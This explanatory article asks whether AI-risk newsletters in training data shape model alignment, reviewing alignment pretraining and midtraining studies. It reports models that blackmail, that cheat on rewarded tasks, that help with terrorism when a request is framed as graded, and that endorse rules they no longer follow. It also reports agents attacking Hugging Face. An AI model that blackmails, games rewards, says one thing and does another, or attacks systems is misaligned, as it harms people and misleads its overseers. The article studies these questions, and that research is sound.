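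On multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the order Tice and colleagues would predict, but with smaller gaps. On most tests that used ordinary conversations, the two models trained on extra documents did about equally well. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. In some tests, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. The researchers suspect that any text on the subject may make a model more aware of the issue.

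The blackmail test bears on Anthropic's theory that stories of evil AIs teach models to blackmail. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best, as the theory suggests. But the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did at least as well as the one with no extra documents, when the theory suggests it should have done worse. Anthropic could reply that the model had already been trained on plenty of such stories from the web, so a few more made no difference.

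Other teams disagree on when in training the text has to appear, which matters for newsletters because their posts would be scattered through a whole crawl. Tice and colleagues found that a small amount at the end of training captured most of the benefit. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, inserting short first-person comments on values, in the voice of the future assistant, into about 10 percent of the documents. Models trained on these comments from the start followed the intended values better, and made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than models given them only at the end. On the dilemmas, the advantage grew from about 4 points to 19 when the team moved to a larger model with more training text. Late comments were still enough to help models resist jailbreaks.

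Those comments train a model to speak as a good assistant, whereas a newsletter describes AIs from the outside. The result is some evidence that early text can have lasting effects, but weak evidence about newsletters.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which tested models of up to 110 billion parameters. In its invented task, a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the most profitable option. The largest model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two approaches conflicted, it followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

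The researchers then changed 164 of the practice examples, or 2 percent, to favour profit. The model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the rules about as much as before. Similarly, a model could learn everything Mowshowitz has written about rogue AI and discuss it at length without acting any differently.

Baines and colleagues also found that the model followed two of the rules less often when they replaced documents that showed models obeying those rules with general descriptions of obedient models. They caution that AI companies may use better methods than those they could reproduce from public information.

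Some misbehaviour may have little to do with what models have read about AI. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment of August 2026 in which Anthropic researchers trained a Claude model on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated in a copy of the situation that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but it refused to help with terrorism unless the researchers made the request look like a graded task. This suggests the model learned a habit from its rewards, because a model imitating the evil AI of science fiction would have no reason to limit its misbehaviour to graded tasks.

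### What nobody has tested

No experiment seems to have used newsletter text. These studies used synthetic documents, and the most effective documents repeated a clear lesson about how an AI behaves. Tice and colleagues had an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question. Newsletter writers, by contrast, cover a scandal once or twice, argue about it and quote people who disagree. A single issue of the Center's newsletter may cover an AI that breaks the rules, another that makes a mathematical discovery, and a Senate bill.

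The amounts of text also differ greatly. The smallest that Tice and colleagues tried was 500 million tokens at the end of training, about 0.09 percent of the model's training data. By the estimate above, it would take about 340 newsletter writers as prolific as Mowshowitz to reach that share of a corpus as large as Dolma. If the absolute amount matters and the share doesn't, about 60 would be enough. Tice and colleagues say it is an open question which of the two matters, and cite research on deliberately poisoned training data which found that the number of poisoned documents needed to affect a model stays nearly constant as models grow.

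The content of the text could matter as much as its quantity. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a warning from alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that the problem may get far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written much more negatively about such AIs. If he is right, an essay about an imagined superintelligence could influence a future model more than a report on Fable's latest test scores, though newsletter titles rarely mention hypothetical systems.

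Tice and colleagues have not asked people to write less about AI's dangers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a commenter objected that a model needs context to understand what it should avoid. The team replied that they didn't expect to recommend removing discussion of AI from training data, since a model that knew little about AI would be worse at helping with safety research. Their results suggest that developers gain more by adding good examples than by deleting bad ones.

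A direct test wouldn't cost much by the industry's standards. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, and they have published the models for others to use. Researchers could take two copies of an existing model and, late in training, add the archives of the Center, Import AI and Mowshowitz to one and the same amount of ordinary technology news to the other. They would need to repeat the training several times for each copy to separate a real difference from chance. They would also need to test the models as agents, because OpenAI found no clear effect in such tests.
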